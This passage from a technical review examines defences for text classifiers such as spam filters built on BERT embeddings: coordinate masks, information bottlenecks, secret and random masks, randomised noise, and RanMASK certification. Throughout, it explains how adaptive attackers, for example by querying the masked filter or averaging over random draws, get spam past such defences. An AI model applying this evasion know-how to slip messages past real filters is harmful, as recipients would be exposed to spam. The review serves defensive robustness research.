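An invented example shows what such a test can miss. A spam message has the embedding (1, 1, 1), and the head has weights (1, 1, 1) and b = −1. The spammer can use rewrite A, which lowers the third coordinate by 2.5, or rewrite B, which lowers the first by 2.2. The mask removes the third coordinate and, as in DeepCloak, nothing else changes.

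| Message | Score without the mask | Score with the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Rewrite A | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Rewrite B | −0.2 | −1.2 |

Edits A and B both fool the unmasked head, but an attack on that head finds A because A lowers the score most. The masked head blocks A, so a test that reuses A makes the mask look effective. But an attacker who queried the masked head would find B.

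The check missing for DeepCloak only required computing the gradient again with the mask in place. A stronger check would also repeat the gradient step many times, because a single step is a fairly weak attack. According to *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks*, a later method called latent masking, which keeps the features that change least under attack, made a ResNet substantially more robust to a multi-step attack. That result is more encouraging, but it is still for images rather than text.

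The same paper proposes a "mitigation score" for judging feature reduction. The score is the accuracy lost to an attack before the reduction minus the accuracy lost after it. For the ResNet with 2% of its features masked, it would be (94.3 − 29.6) − (91.3 − 42.3) = 15.7 points. Accuracy under attack rose by only 12.7 points. The other 3 points are clean accuracy lost to the mask, which the score counts as a benefit. A mask that reduced the network to guessing would get the highest score, because an attack could not lower its accuracy any further.

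### Choosing words that are costly to change

The spam-filter study by Zhang and colleagues avoids the problem of old attacks by running a new attack on every candidate word list. The search maximises G(θ) + λ·S(θ), where G is accuracy and S is the number of words a spammer must change. It starts with an empty list. For each word not yet on the list, the program trains an SVM on the list plus that word, measures its accuracy, and attacks it to count the changes the spam needs. It then adds the word with the highest total and repeats until the list is long enough. Zhang and colleagues set λ as high as they could without losing more than about one percentage point of detection on unaltered spam.

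Ordinary feature selection keeps the words that give the best accuracy, without considering attacks. It tends to discard words that repeat evidence the filter already has, which makes evasion easier because the attacker has fewer words to disguise. Suppose a spam email contains twelve typical spam words, each with a weight of 1, and the filter blocks any email that scores above 5.5. The spammer has to disguise seven words to get the email through. If selection keeps only four of the twelve and lowers the threshold to 1.5, the filter still catches the original email, but the spammer has to disguise only three words.

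Simulating an attack on every candidate is slow, so a faster check would be useful. Earlier work suggested measuring how evenly a filter spreads its weights, on the theory that a spammer must change more words if no single word matters much. Zhang and colleagues trained 200 linear classifiers and found almost no correlation between this evenness and the number of changes needed. They suggest that evenness is a poor predictor because it ignores which words occur in the emails.

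Their second experiment used malicious PDF files. An attacker can easily add objects to a PDF but can't easily remove any without breaking the file. The adversarial selection mostly kept features whose values are higher in malicious files, and an attacker can't lower those values by adding objects. A word filter could similarly resist insertion attacks by counting only words that suggest spam and ignoring those that suggest legitimate mail. This defence doesn't work for embeddings, because added text can push any coordinate up or down.

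Zhang and colleagues defer features that have no direct link to the input, such as embedding coordinates, to future work. For these, they suggest listing changes that an attacker can make to real samples and searching only among those. The mask acts after the encoder, so if the encoder is fixed, a builder can embed a large pool of rewrites once and reuse the saved vectors to score every mask. Choosing 384 of 768 coordinates one at a time would still require comparing about 221,000 masks and training a new head for each. The saved pool is only suitable for choosing the mask, and testing the mask requires a new search.

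### Compressing BERT's output

The nearest experiments on text compress BERT's output before it reaches the classifier. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, added a layer that replaces the 768 numbers with 100 or 200 and penalises these for carrying information about the text. Training minimises

L + β · KL(P(T|X) ‖ Q(T))

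where L is the classification error, T the compressed vector and X the text. The second term measures how far the distribution of T for a particular text departs from a reference distribution Q, which is the same for all texts, and β sets the price of that departure.

In the simplest version, each number in T has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the reference has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The penalty for one number is then

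½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The penalty is zero if μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every text, in which case the number is pure noise and the classifier learns to ignore it. A number with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 has a penalty of 2.32. With β = 0.1, the value used in the paper, the number has to reduce the classification error by at least 0.23 to be worth keeping. The layer therefore works like a soft learned mask that removes information unless it helps with the task.

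The table shows accuracy under TextFooler, which could change at most 15% of the words and queried each classifier directly.

| Dataset | Clean, BERT | Clean, with bottleneck | Under attack, BERT | Under attack, with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (short film reviews) | 93.2% | 93.3% | 25.3% | 37.6% |
| AG News | 94.5% | 94.2% | 9.1% | 68.6% |
| IMDB | 91.5% | 91.5% | 0.8% | 52.2% |

These gains are large, with almost no loss of clean accuracy, and old attacks can't explain them. When attacks could change any number of words, accuracy on SST-2 was 21.1% with the bottleneck and 5.6% without it. The comparison with other defences is closer. On AG News, InfoBERT, which also restricts information but at the input, reached 65.0%, and two forms of adversarial training did slightly better than the bottleneck against BERT-Attack. Making the layer smaller or β larger helped until the layer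 started to remove useful information as well.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Subspace Defense*, passed BERT's output through a much narrower bottleneck. One linear layer reduces the 768 numbers to a handful, a second expands them back to 768, and a linear classifier classifies the result. The training loss penalises the difference between the original and reconstructed vectors, and any statistical dependence between what the layers keep and what they discard. The method also uses adversarial training. Robustness was highest with 5 to 10 dimensions. The next table shows accuracy under TextFooler with parts of the method removed.

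| Version | IMDB | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5.3% | 14.7% | 6.1% |
| Full method | 78.6% | 49.3% | 43.6% |
| No projection | 34.7% | 33.2% | 29.4% |
| No independence penalty | 41.3% | 37.3% | 26.5% |
| No adversarial training | 45.5% | 41.0% | 36.4% |

Zheng and colleagues credit the projection with most of the improvement. But the two extra layers are linear, so a linear head on the encoder's output h can compute the same function without them, just as it can without a mask. The bottleneck between them doesn't restrict the head, because a linear head needs only one direction of the embedding to separate two classes, and only three to separate the four classes of AG News.

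The gain must therefore come from what the extra layers do during training. Any part of h outside the chosen subspace raises the reconstruction penalty, so BERT learns to produce embeddings that lie almost entirely inside it. With a fixed encoder, the penalty couldn't change h, and most of the benefit might disappear. On SST-2, the version with the projection but no independence penalty did slightly worse than the version with no projection, which also suggests that compression alone does not help.

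One of their preliminary experiments is closer to a mask on fixed embeddings. They found the main directions in which the embeddings of unaltered reviews vary, and projected the embeddings of attacked reviews onto them. This made the classifier considerably more accurate on the attacked reviews. From the description, they seem to have applied the projection to rewrites that TextFooler had already found, so the result may have the same weakness as DeepCloak's.

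The two papers' figures are hard to compare. InfoBERT's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News is 65.0% in the bottleneck paper and 25.1% in *Subspace Defense*, a larger gap than most differences between defences. Different attack settings probably caused this gap.

### Removing half the coordinates

Masking half the coordinates of a sentence embedding at random usually reduces performance only slightly. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) removed a random half of the coordinates from the embeddings of six encoders and repeated this ten times. On 12 classification tasks, the shortened embeddings kept 95.4% to 98.2% of their original performance. On 14 search tasks, they kept 94.6% to 99.6% with five of the encoders and 87.3% with the sixth, Contriever.

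Duplication among the coordinates did not explain this result. Takeshita and colleagues trained two encoders in a way that reduced the correlations between coordinates. The encoders got better at search, but halving their embeddings did no more harm than before. Unusually large coordinates did not explain the result either, since deleting them made almost no difference for five encoders and slightly improved the sixth.

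Takeshita and colleagues then removed coordinates one at a time and found many whose removal improved the average score, including 430 of E5-large's 1,024 coordinates on the classification tasks. This is weak evidence that a learned mask would help, because all the resulting scores were within about 0.001 of one another. If most coordinates hardly matter, roughly half of them will seem harmful by chance. Removing all the "harmful" coordinates together did improve search with some encoders, such as Sentence-T5, but they appear to have used the same tasks to choose the coordinates and to measure the improvement, which would exaggerate it. No coordinate was harmful on all 13 search datasets they examined, so a mask learned for one task may not suit another.

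A projection also did better than a random mask on classification. When Takeshita and colleagues halved the size of the embeddings by projecting them onto the directions of greatest variation, performance stayed between 98.5% and 100.4% of the original.

### What redundancy means for an attacker

If a classifier can recognise spam from half of an embedding's coordinates, half are usually also enough for a rewrite to make spam look legitimate to it. How often a rewrite still fools the classifier after masking depends on how far it moves the embedding past the decision boundary.

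A text's score is the sum of the contributions wᵢeᵢ, plus b. A mask keeps each coordinate with probability ½, and the builder halves b to match. The masked score is half the original score on average, and its standard deviation is half the square root of Σ(wᵢeᵢ)². In an example where the squares add up to 4 and the masked scores roughly follow a bell curve, the standard deviation is 1.

| Text | Unmasked score | Masks that give the same answer |
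|---|---|---|
| Typical spam, unaltered | 4 | 98% |
| Rewrite that barely gets through | −0.2 | 54% |
| Rewrite that gets through easily | −2 | 84% |
| Rewrite that looks entirely legitimate | −4 | 98% |

A random mask blocks nearly half of the rewrites that only just fool the unmasked head, but hardly any of those that fool it by a wide margin. TextFooler tends to produce rewrites that only just succeed, because it stops as soon as the classifier's answer changes. Almost any change to a classifier will therefore defeat many saved TextFooler rewrites, even if the change doesn't make the classifier more robust.

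This probably explains much of a result that appears to support masking, reported by Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024) in *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*. They trained ten neural networks to classify film reviews, using Word2Vec vectors of 100 to 1,100 numbers per word. Then they attacked each network with a version of TextFooler and ran the rewritten reviews through all ten. The networks classified 22% to 33% of the rewritten reviews correctly when the attack had targeted them, but 68% to 86% when it had targeted another network. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that an attack works well only on networks whose vectors are the same length as those of the network it targeted.

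The paper's results suggest that something other than vector length limits how well rewrites transfer between networks. If length mattered, rewrites should transfer better between networks of similar size. But average accuracy on one another's rewrites was 78% among the five largest networks, whose vectors differ in length by at most 200, and also 78% between the five largest and the five smallest. Each network also had its own training run and its own word vectors, and those differences alone may be enough to make a borderline rewrite fail. Testing rewrites made against one network on another of the same size would show whether they are.

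Chattopadhyay and colleagues propose letting three or five of the networks vote. The votes classified 64% to 86% of the saved rewrites correctly, about the same as a single network that the attack had not targeted. These rewrites all came from attacks on a single network. An attacker who queried the vote itself could look for a rewrite that fools most of the networks in it.

An attacker who can't query the real filter can use a substitute and push messages further past its decision boundary. In the spam-filter study, Zhang and colleagues note that messages that barely fool a substitute filter will rarely fool the real one, so their simulated spammer lowered the substitute's score as far as the permitted number of word changes allowed. This requires changing more words, and there may not be enough good synonyms to get far past the boundary when the text has to keep its meaning. A mask could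 delay such an attacker somewhat, but it loses this advantage against one who can query the masked filter.

Redundancy can help the defender if the attacker can change only a few features. *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features* (2019) describes a vote among many classifiers that each use a random selection of features. The selections are small enough that, if any few features are corrupted, more than half of the classifiers use none of them. The method depends on the same evidence appearing in many features. If the right answer required three particular features out of 1,000, each classifier would need almost 800 features for an even chance of having all three. Embeddings probably contain enough repeated evidence, but a single synonym can change all 768 coordinates, so the attacker could affect every classifier in the vote.

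### The missing test

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that learns a coordinate mask for a fixed sentence encoder and then attacks the masked classifier with synonyms and insertions chosen to fool it. Such an experiment may exist under another name, because researchers also call similar operations feature selection, latent masking or subspace projection.

The experiment would take few resources. A builder could embed a few thousand messages and their rewrites, mask the coordinates that rewriting changes most relative to how much they differ between spam and legitimate mail, and retrain the classifier head. The result should be compared with an unmasked head, a head with a random mask of the same size, and an unmasked head trained on the same rewrites. Without the last comparison, any gain might come from the additional data. The builder would then need to test each classifier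 with an attack designed against it.

For insertions, there is a reason to expect little from such a mask. With an encoder that averages its token outputs, and the earlier simplification that tokens don't affect one another, adding k harmless tokens with average embedding x to a message of n tokens changes its embedding from e to

e′ = e + (k / (n + k)) · (x − e)

If the added text resembles ordinary legitimate mail, every coordinate moves, on average, the same fraction of the way from its typical value in spam to its typical value in legitimate mail. For example, adding ten tokens to a ten-token message moves each coordinate halfway on average. No coordinate is more sensitive than another relative to the information it carries, so there is no basis for masking some coordinates rather than others. Synonyms don't systematically move the embedding towards legitimate mail, so some coordinates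 could more easily be both unstable and uninformative.

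## Experiments with secret and random masks

Secret and random masks do well in experiments where the attacker doesn't know about them. In the closest published test, a secret key selected 10 of an image detector's 1,728 features, and accuracy under attack rose from 0.6% to 55.7%. But the attack targeted a different classifier, so the result mostly shows that it failed to transfer. Several defences that draw new random values for every query lost most or all of their advantage when attackers averaged over the randomness.

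### Ten features chosen by a key

In *Effectiveness of Random Deep Feature Selection for Securing Image Manipulation Detectors*, Barni, Nowroozi and colleagues (2019) worked on detectors for altered photographs, such as resized ones. They removed the last layers of a neural network trained for this task and used the rest as a fixed encoder. They then used a secret key to choose K of the encoder's N features and trained a new head on only those K. The same method applied to a sentence encoder would be a secret coordinate mask.

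The attacker in this experiment knew the original network completely but did not know that the defender had changed anything. The attacks adjusted altered photographs until the original network classified them as untouched, and they succeeded at least 98% of the time. Barni and colleagues then ran the same photographs through the new heads. The table shows the results for resized photographs under a repeated version of the attack used on DeepCloak. Each figure for a reduced set of features is an average over 50 random selections.

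| Features kept | First network, clean | First network, attacked | Second network, clean | Second network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (1,728 and 3,200) | 98.0% | 0.6% | 100% | 75.2% |
| 200 | 97.8% | 13.7% | 99.7% | 69.6% |
| 50 | 97.4% | 35.9% | 96.8% | 66.8% |
| 10 | 95.0% | 55.7% | 78.6% | 59.9% |
| 5 | 91.0% | 61.6% | 74.4% | 58.7% |

With the first network, the random selection seems to work very well, though it lowers clean accuracy by three points. With the second, a new head on all the features resisted three quarters of the attacked photographs, and dropping features made the results worse. The type of head can matter as much as the selection of features. In another test on the second network, with altered-contrast photographs, a retrained neural head using all the features classified 34.0% of the attacked photographs correctly, while an SVM classified 94.6% correctly.

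The attack searched for the weakest change that fooled the original network, so many of the photographs, like TextFooler's rewrites, probably ended up just past the decision boundary. As the key selects fewer features, the new head's boundary differs more from the old one, until its answers for such photographs are close to random. The accuracy of 55.7% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing between two classes.

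Accuracy under attack is also biased, because only altered photographs were attacked, so a detector that leans towards answering "altered" will look robust. This probably explains why, on the contrast task, the first network with a new head on all its features correctly classified 80.5% of unattacked photographs and 93.9% of attacked ones.

Barni and colleagues leave to future work an attacker who knows about the random selection and lacks only the key. They suggest that such an attacker could target the average of all the classifiers that the key might produce. For a linear head on an embedding, if the mask keeps each coordinate with probability k and the weights stay the same, the average of w·(m ⊙ e) is k·(w·e), which is the unmasked head scaled by k. The attacker can therefore use an ordinary unmasked head as the substitute, though the match is only approximate if the weights are retrained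 for each mask.

Barni and colleagues warn that pushing an attack further past the substitute model's decision boundary doesn't reliably make it transfer between image networks, whose boundaries are complicated. A linear head has a flat boundary, so pushing further should work better there.

### Two spam filters that take turns

*Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics* (Colbaugh, Glass and Bauer, 2012) describes an older spam experiment with a stronger attacker. The researchers started with 2,000 emails, half of them spam, and compressed their word counts into 20 features. They trained one linear classifier on all 20 features and two more, each on a random selection of 10. The defence switched at random between the two smaller classifiers.

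The simulated attacker added the same shift a to the feature vectors and chose it to maximise

Σ loss(yᵢ, w·(xᵢ + a)) − α‖a‖³

The first part is the classifier's total error on the emails xᵢ with labels yᵢ. The second part penalises large shifts, because a message that is changed too much no longer conveys the spammer's offer. Colbaugh and colleagues computed separate attacks for the single classifier and the alternating pair, whereas Barni and colleagues reused an old attack on a new defence.

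| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier with 20 features | 98.4% | 66.1% |
| Two classifiers with 10 features each, alternating | 96.2% | 86.8% |

This is the best result for random feature selection in spam filtering, although Colbaugh and colleagues present it as preliminary. The attack moved points in a space of 20 features and did not have to produce an actual email. It also applied the same shift to every message, which is much weaker than searching for a change to each message separately. The right comparison would be with a single classifier trained to expect such shifts, but the description does not make clear whether the one tested had been.

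Average accuracy also overstates the security of a filter that switches at random between two classifiers. A message that fools only one of them gets through half the time, so it counts as half an error, but a spammer can send it again. If all the errors were of this kind, the 13.2% error rate would mean that 26.4% of messages fooled one classifier or the other, compared with 33.9% for the single classifier.

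### When a secret works like a key

The argument for secret masks is that they follow Kerckhoffs's principle, with the mask as the key. Taran and colleagues set out conditions for such a defence in 2018. The secret transformation should not depend on the data. The key should be random, unique to each classifier and at least as unpredictable as the input. The attacker should have no access to the system's internal values.

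Their own transformation shuffled the pixels of each image in a secret order before classification. On handwritten digits, this lowered the error rate under three versions of a strong attack from about 100% to between 9% and 15%, but raised the error rate on unattacked digits from 1% to 3%. The attacked images were apparently made using a classifier without the secret step, so these results also depend on how well the attacks transfer from one classifier to another.

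A random coordinate mask easily meets the first condition, but a learned mask doesn't. An attacker who repeated the selection on similar messages would not get an identical mask. If many coordinates are almost equally useful, chance decides which of them the rule removes. But the attacker should still find the few clearly unstable coordinates, which are the reason for learning a mask. A builder could learn the mask separately on two halves of the data and compare the results to estimate how much of it an attacker would recover.

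There are also far too many random masks to guess: about 2⁸⁶ ways to choose 10 features from 1,728, and 2⁷⁶⁸ masks for a BERT embedding. Taran and colleagues' stricter condition is based on how much information the key holds compared with the input. If English carries about ten bits of information per word, a 768-bit key would cover a message of up to 77 words, enough for a text message but not a long email.

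This way of counting comes from ciphers, where a key that is almost right is useless. But embeddings are so redundant that heads trained with two different random masks will usually agree, even if each mask keeps half the coordinates and the two share only about a quarter of all coordinates. An attacker can therefore use almost any mask in place of the secret one.

Keeping the internal values hidden is harder for a mask than for some other secrets. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, also scramble images with a key, but within small blocks to preserve more of the picture. They give the attacker the network's weights and withhold only the key. In the best case, the network correctly classified 92.3% of ordinary images and 91.5% of images attacked using a guessed key, while an undefended network correctly classified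 95.5% of ordinary images. The same leak would expose a coordinate mask on a linear head, because the effective weights m ⊙ w show which coordinates are zero. Even without a leak, an attacker can reconstruct those weights from exact scores.

In *The Taboo Trap*, Shumailov, Mullins and colleagues (2019) use a key for a more modest purpose. They train an image classifier to keep some of its internal values below set limits on ordinary images, and raise an alarm when an image pushes a value over its limit. The key determines which values have limits and what the limits are. On handwritten digits, one version caught 99% of the images that fooled the classifier in a single-step attack, but only 14% of those from an attack that searched step by step. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that such searches break the defence, and offer it as a method that takes little computation and protects against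 attacks that also take little. They also suggest giving different products different keys, so that an attack developed on one doesn't work on another.

### A hidden mask is one draw among many

A fair test would use an attacker who knows how the defender draws the mask but not which mask was drawn. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) specifies such an attacker for an image defence with a secret list of zeros and ones. The attacker treats each bit as the toss of a biased coin and averages over several possible biases, because the true bias is also unknown. Barni and colleagues proposed much the same test seven years earlier.

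An attacker facing a masked text classifier could draw 50 masks, train a head for each on similar data, and search for a rewrite that fools nearly all of them. They could then test the rewrite on heads trained with 50 new masks. If it fools 45 of the new heads, it has roughly a 90% chance of fooling the real one, because the defender's mask comes from the same distribution. The defence therefore relies on rewrites that fool most masks being rare, which depends on the encoder and on how far a rewrite can move the embedding.

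The choice of substitute classifier is worth testing separately. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compares attacks built on undefended image classifiers with attacks built on the weakest, median and strongest defended ones. For secret masks, an equivalent test would compare attacks built on unmasked substitutes with attacks built on randomly masked ones. No such experiment on sentence embeddings seems to have appeared.

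Giving every user a different mask changes how many people receive a message. In the previous section's example, a rewrite that barely fools the unmasked head fools 54% of random masks, so it would reach about half of users instead of everyone, as it would with one shared filter. But a message that the unmasked head barely blocks would reach 46% of users instead of none. Even typical spam, which the unmasked head blocks comfortably, would get past 2% of the masks and reach about 23,000 of a million phones.

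Using several masks at once can recover some of the lost accuracy. *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* (Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues, 2019) added up the outputs of up to 25 classifiers, each with its own secret pixel order. On small colour photographs with no attack, the error rate was 47% for one shuffled classifier, 39% for 25 together and 21% for the ordinary classifier. Masking an embedding probably reduces accuracy much less, because shuffling pixels destroys the patterns that an image network relies on. But adding up the scores of many masked linear heads produces another linear head that uses nearly all the coordinates, so little of the masking remains.

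### New noise for every query

A defender can also draw new random values each time someone submits a text, which gives the attacker inconsistent answers. Taran and colleagues (2019) argue against this because the classifier can then train only for the average draw, whereas a fixed key lets it adapt to one transformation.

Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tried this on BERT and RoBERTa in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*. Their method, AdvFooler, adds a little random noise to the input of every layer and needs no retraining. They set the noise so that clean accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. The table shows results against TextFooler, without and with the noise.

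| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, BERT | 94.2%, 93.7% | 36.8%, 50.1% | 317, 701 |
| AG News, RoBERTa | 95.1%, 94.2% | 41.0%, 53.3% | 336, 717 |
| IMDB, BERT | 92.1%, 91.9% | 11.9%, 49.1% | 439, 2,759 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 93.2%, 92.7% | 11.4%, 63.7% | 456, 3,255 |

Noise also helped classifiers that had already been adversarially trained. For example, BERT trained with FreeLB improved from 28.9% to 50.3% on IMDB.

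The gains come from misleading the search, because noise can make TextFooler rank the words in the wrong order of importance. In the earlier example, deleting "guarantee" lowered the spam probability to 0.70 and deleting "investment" lowered it to 0.80. If every answer contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the attacker ranks these two words wrongly 24% of the time. Submitting each version ten times and averaging the answers shrinks the noise by a factor of √10 and reduces the chance of a wrong ranking to 1.3%.

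Hoang and colleagues prove that, for small noise, the disturbed importance scores are centred on the true ones, so an attacker can estimate the true scores by averaging. They also write that texts which fool the original model still fool the randomised one. AdvFooler therefore makes those texts harder to find without removing them. Hoang and colleagues report that it also helped against label-only and white-box attacks, but TextFooler, as they used it, did not average the noisy answers. An attack that averages would better test how much protection remains, though needing ten times as many queries would matter to an attacker with a limited budget.

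If a classifier uses a fixed public encoder, the attacker can avoid much of this work by computing embeddings without noise on their own computer, so only the head's answers remain uncertain. If the defender draws a fresh mask for every query, the answers vary around k·(w·e) plus a constant, and averaging them gives the score of an ordinary unmasked head. A spammer may not need to average. Each copy of a message gets a new mask, so sending it repeatedly to the same person will eventually get one through.

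Two recent papers on other defences avoid fresh randomness for this reason. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) rejects a version of its method that returns one of two values at random, because an attacker can repeat a query until both values appear. The paper puts the expected number of queries at five when the two values are equally likely, but with independent draws it should be three: one for the first value and an average of two more for the other. *ADS-C* (2026), which is meant to stop people from using a classifier's answers to copy it, makes its changes a fixed function of the input, so repeating a query reveals nothing new.

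A spam filter could do the same by deriving the mask from the text and a secret key. Resending a message would then always give the same result. But adding a comma would produce a new mask while barely changing the embedding, so an attacker could average the results from ten trivial variants instead of ten identical copies.

### What averaging did to earlier defences

The designers of randomised defences for image classifiers tested them with attacks that treated each random draw as if it were the whole classifier. Other researchers later repeated the tests with attacks that allowed for the randomness. These attacks compute the gradient for many draws and follow the average to find changes that fool the classifier on most draws.

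*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) report the following accuracies under attack.

| Defence | Earlier attack | Attack that allows for the randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| ME-Net, which discards random pixels and reconstructs the image | 35% | 15% |
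| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Mixup Inference, which blends in random other images | about 57% | 43.9% |

The designers of the resizing defence had considered an attack on many random patterns and dismissed it as computationally impossible. In the successful attack, an image counted as a success only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

Averaging over 40 random masks at each step was enough to break ME-Net. The version with adversarial training ended up less accurate than adversarial training alone, which achieves 40% or more. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the attack used in training was too weak to expose the classifier to its worst cases. The same could happen to a text classifier trained on rewrites if the classifier's own noise misleads the search that finds them.

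Mixup Inference gives the clearest comparison of a classifier with and without a random defence. The underlying network, which was already adversarially trained, scored 42.5% on its own. The defence added 1.4 points, whereas its designers' adaptive test had suggested about 14. Their test ran several attacks that each ignored most of the randomness, then averaged the resulting images instead of averaging the gradient at every step.

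All these attacks use the gradients of image networks. Text attackers usually have to try words one at a time, so averaging takes them more work, and the exact figures won't apply to text.

*Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018) describes the image defence most like a fresh coordinate mask. The defence sets random values inside a trained network to zero and is more likely to keep large ones. If it keeps a value h, which happens with probability q, it divides h by q. The average over all draws of the mask is therefore q·(h/q) = h, the same as without a mask.

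*Obfuscated Gradients* reported that averaging the gradient over ten draws reduced the accuracy of stochastic activation pruning to 0%. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, found that the attack had targeted a faulty copy of the defence. The copy did not average its output over many random draws, as the real defence does, so it had to keep more values to stay accurate. Against the correct version, the attack made the network give a chosen wrong answer less than half the time, even after more than 10,000 steps.

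But images built to fool the network without any pruning succeeded 70% of the time. An attacker with full access to a defence should never do worse than one who ignores it, so the full-access attack was flawed. Dhillon and Carlini then took the gradients from the unpruned network and used the pruned one only to check progress. This brought the pruned network's accuracy down to 0.1%. The equivalent attack on a masked text classifier would use an unmasked head to choose the words and their replacements, and query the masked filter only to see whether the finished message gets through.

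## Masking words instead of embedding coordinates

Masking words before encoding can give a guarantee that masking embedding coordinates can't. RanMASK, the best-known such method, classifies many copies of a text, each with most of its words masked at random, and takes a vote over the results. In one test it certified more than half of the news items against any change to five words, although part of that calculation uses an average where a proof needs the worst case. A related method that deletes words also covers insertions, and on spam email it certifies a typical message against ten edits with almost no loss of accuracy. Both methods need a thousand or more encoder runs per text and offer little protection for short messages.

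### Why hidden words can give a proof

Suppose a spammer replaces one word in a 40-word message. If the filter happens to hide that word, the encoder receives the same text as it would have without the attack, so the embedding and the answer are also the same. This holds for any encoder and any head, however badly they handle synonyms.

This argument does not work for a coordinate mask, which is applied after the text is embedded. By then, the new word has probably changed every coordinate that the mask keeps. A proof would need a limit on how much one word can change those coordinates.

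The defender doesn't know which words the attacker changed, so the defence masks words at random many times and calculates how often the changed words must have been masked.

### RanMASK step by step

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, make many copies of a text. In each copy they keep k of the h words, chosen at random, and replace the others with BERT's mask symbol. A classifier labels every copy, and the most common label is the prediction. They train the classifier on texts masked in the same way, because one trained on ordinary text would perform badly with nine words in ten masked.

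If an attacker changes r words, the chance that a copy keeps none of them is

q = C(h − r, k) / C(h, k)

where C(h, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from h. For a text of 40 words with 4 kept, q is 0.81 for two changed words and 0.57 for five.

Copies that keep none of the changed words are identical for the original and the attacked text, so their votes can't change. At worst, the attacker turns every other vote against the right answer. If p is the share of correct votes on the original text, the right answer still wins when

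p − (1 − q) > 0.5

p must be above 0.69 for two changed words and above 0.93 for five. With seven, q is only 0.45, so even a unanimous vote gives no certificate.

Zeng and colleagues use a less demanding condition. The classifier already mislabels some of the copies that an attacker can influence, and the attacker gains nothing by changing those. So they replace 1 − q with β(1 − q), where β is the share of the copies the attacker can influence that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. This is valid if β is known, but β depends on which words the attacker changes. They estimated β for randomly chosen words, found it very close to p, and used p instead.

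| Changed words | q | Correct votes needed, β = 1 | Correct votes needed, β = p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 60% | 56% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 69% | 62% |
| 3 | 0.72 | 78% | 69% |
| 5 | 0.57 | 93% | 87% |
| 6 | 0.51 | 99% | 99% |

An attacker doesn't choose words at random. If a film review is positive only because of the word "love", nearly all the copies that keep "love" are classified correctly, so β for that word is close to 1. For a 40-word text with 90% correct votes and five changed words, the result is 0.516 with β = p, which passes, but 0.473 with β = 1, which doesn't. Certificates that pass only with β = p are therefore estimates. Setting β to 1 gives a proof, but the certificates are somewhat smaller.

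There are usually too many possible copies to check them all, so Zeng and colleagues sample 5,000 and calculate a lower limit for p with 95% confidence. The argument still holds if the attacker knows the network and the masking rate, whereas a secret coordinate mask is no longer useful once it leaks.

### What it certifies and what it costs

Zeng and colleagues tested different masking rates on AG News and SST-2, a set of short film reviews. The last column gives the largest number of changed words at which they could certify at least half of the texts, counting misclassified texts as failures.

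| Dataset | Words hidden | Clean accuracy | Changed words certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 40% | 96.2% | 1 |
| AG News | 80% | 92.0% | 3 |
| AG News | 90% | 91.1% | 5 |
| AG News | 95% | 85.8% | 5 |
| SST-2 | 30% | 92.4% | 1 |
| SST-2 | 70% | 83.3% | 2 |
| SST-2 | 90% | 49.6% | none |

When Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, ran RanMASK again on AG News, they got four words instead of five.

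Certification lowers accuracy much more on reviews than on news. A news item has many words that indicate its topic, and a few of them usually remain after masking. The sentiment of a review may depend on one or two words, and the classifier can only guess when those are masked.

A certificate isn't always desirable. RanMASK's covers any replacement words, including opposites. A review classifier certified against two word changes must give the same answer after "excellent" becomes "terrible", which is wrong. This is less of a problem for spam, because changing two words rarely turns a sales pitch into a harmless message.

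Zeng and colleagues also ran ordinary synonym search attacks against the defended classifier. The attacks could query the classifier but were not adapted to its random masks. The table shows accuracy on AG News under TextFooler, which reduced undefended BERT's accuracy to 5.6%.

| Words hidden | Averaging the scores | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.2% | 68.6% |
| 90% | 47.3% | 51.9% |

With voting, masking 5% of the words seems to be the better defence, although it certifies almost nothing. As with SAFER, the votes are nearly unanimous, so TextFooler gets no feedback. Averaging removes most of this effect and reverses the ranking of the two masking rates.

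### Why one inserted word breaks the proof

RanMASK's bound compares two texts position by position, so they must have the same number of words. Suppose a spammer adds a word to a 40-word message. Masking the added word leaves a mask symbol in its place, so every masked copy of the new message has 41 items, while every masked copy of the original has 40. The proof requires some of these copies to be identical, so it no longer applies. Replacing one word with two has the same effect.

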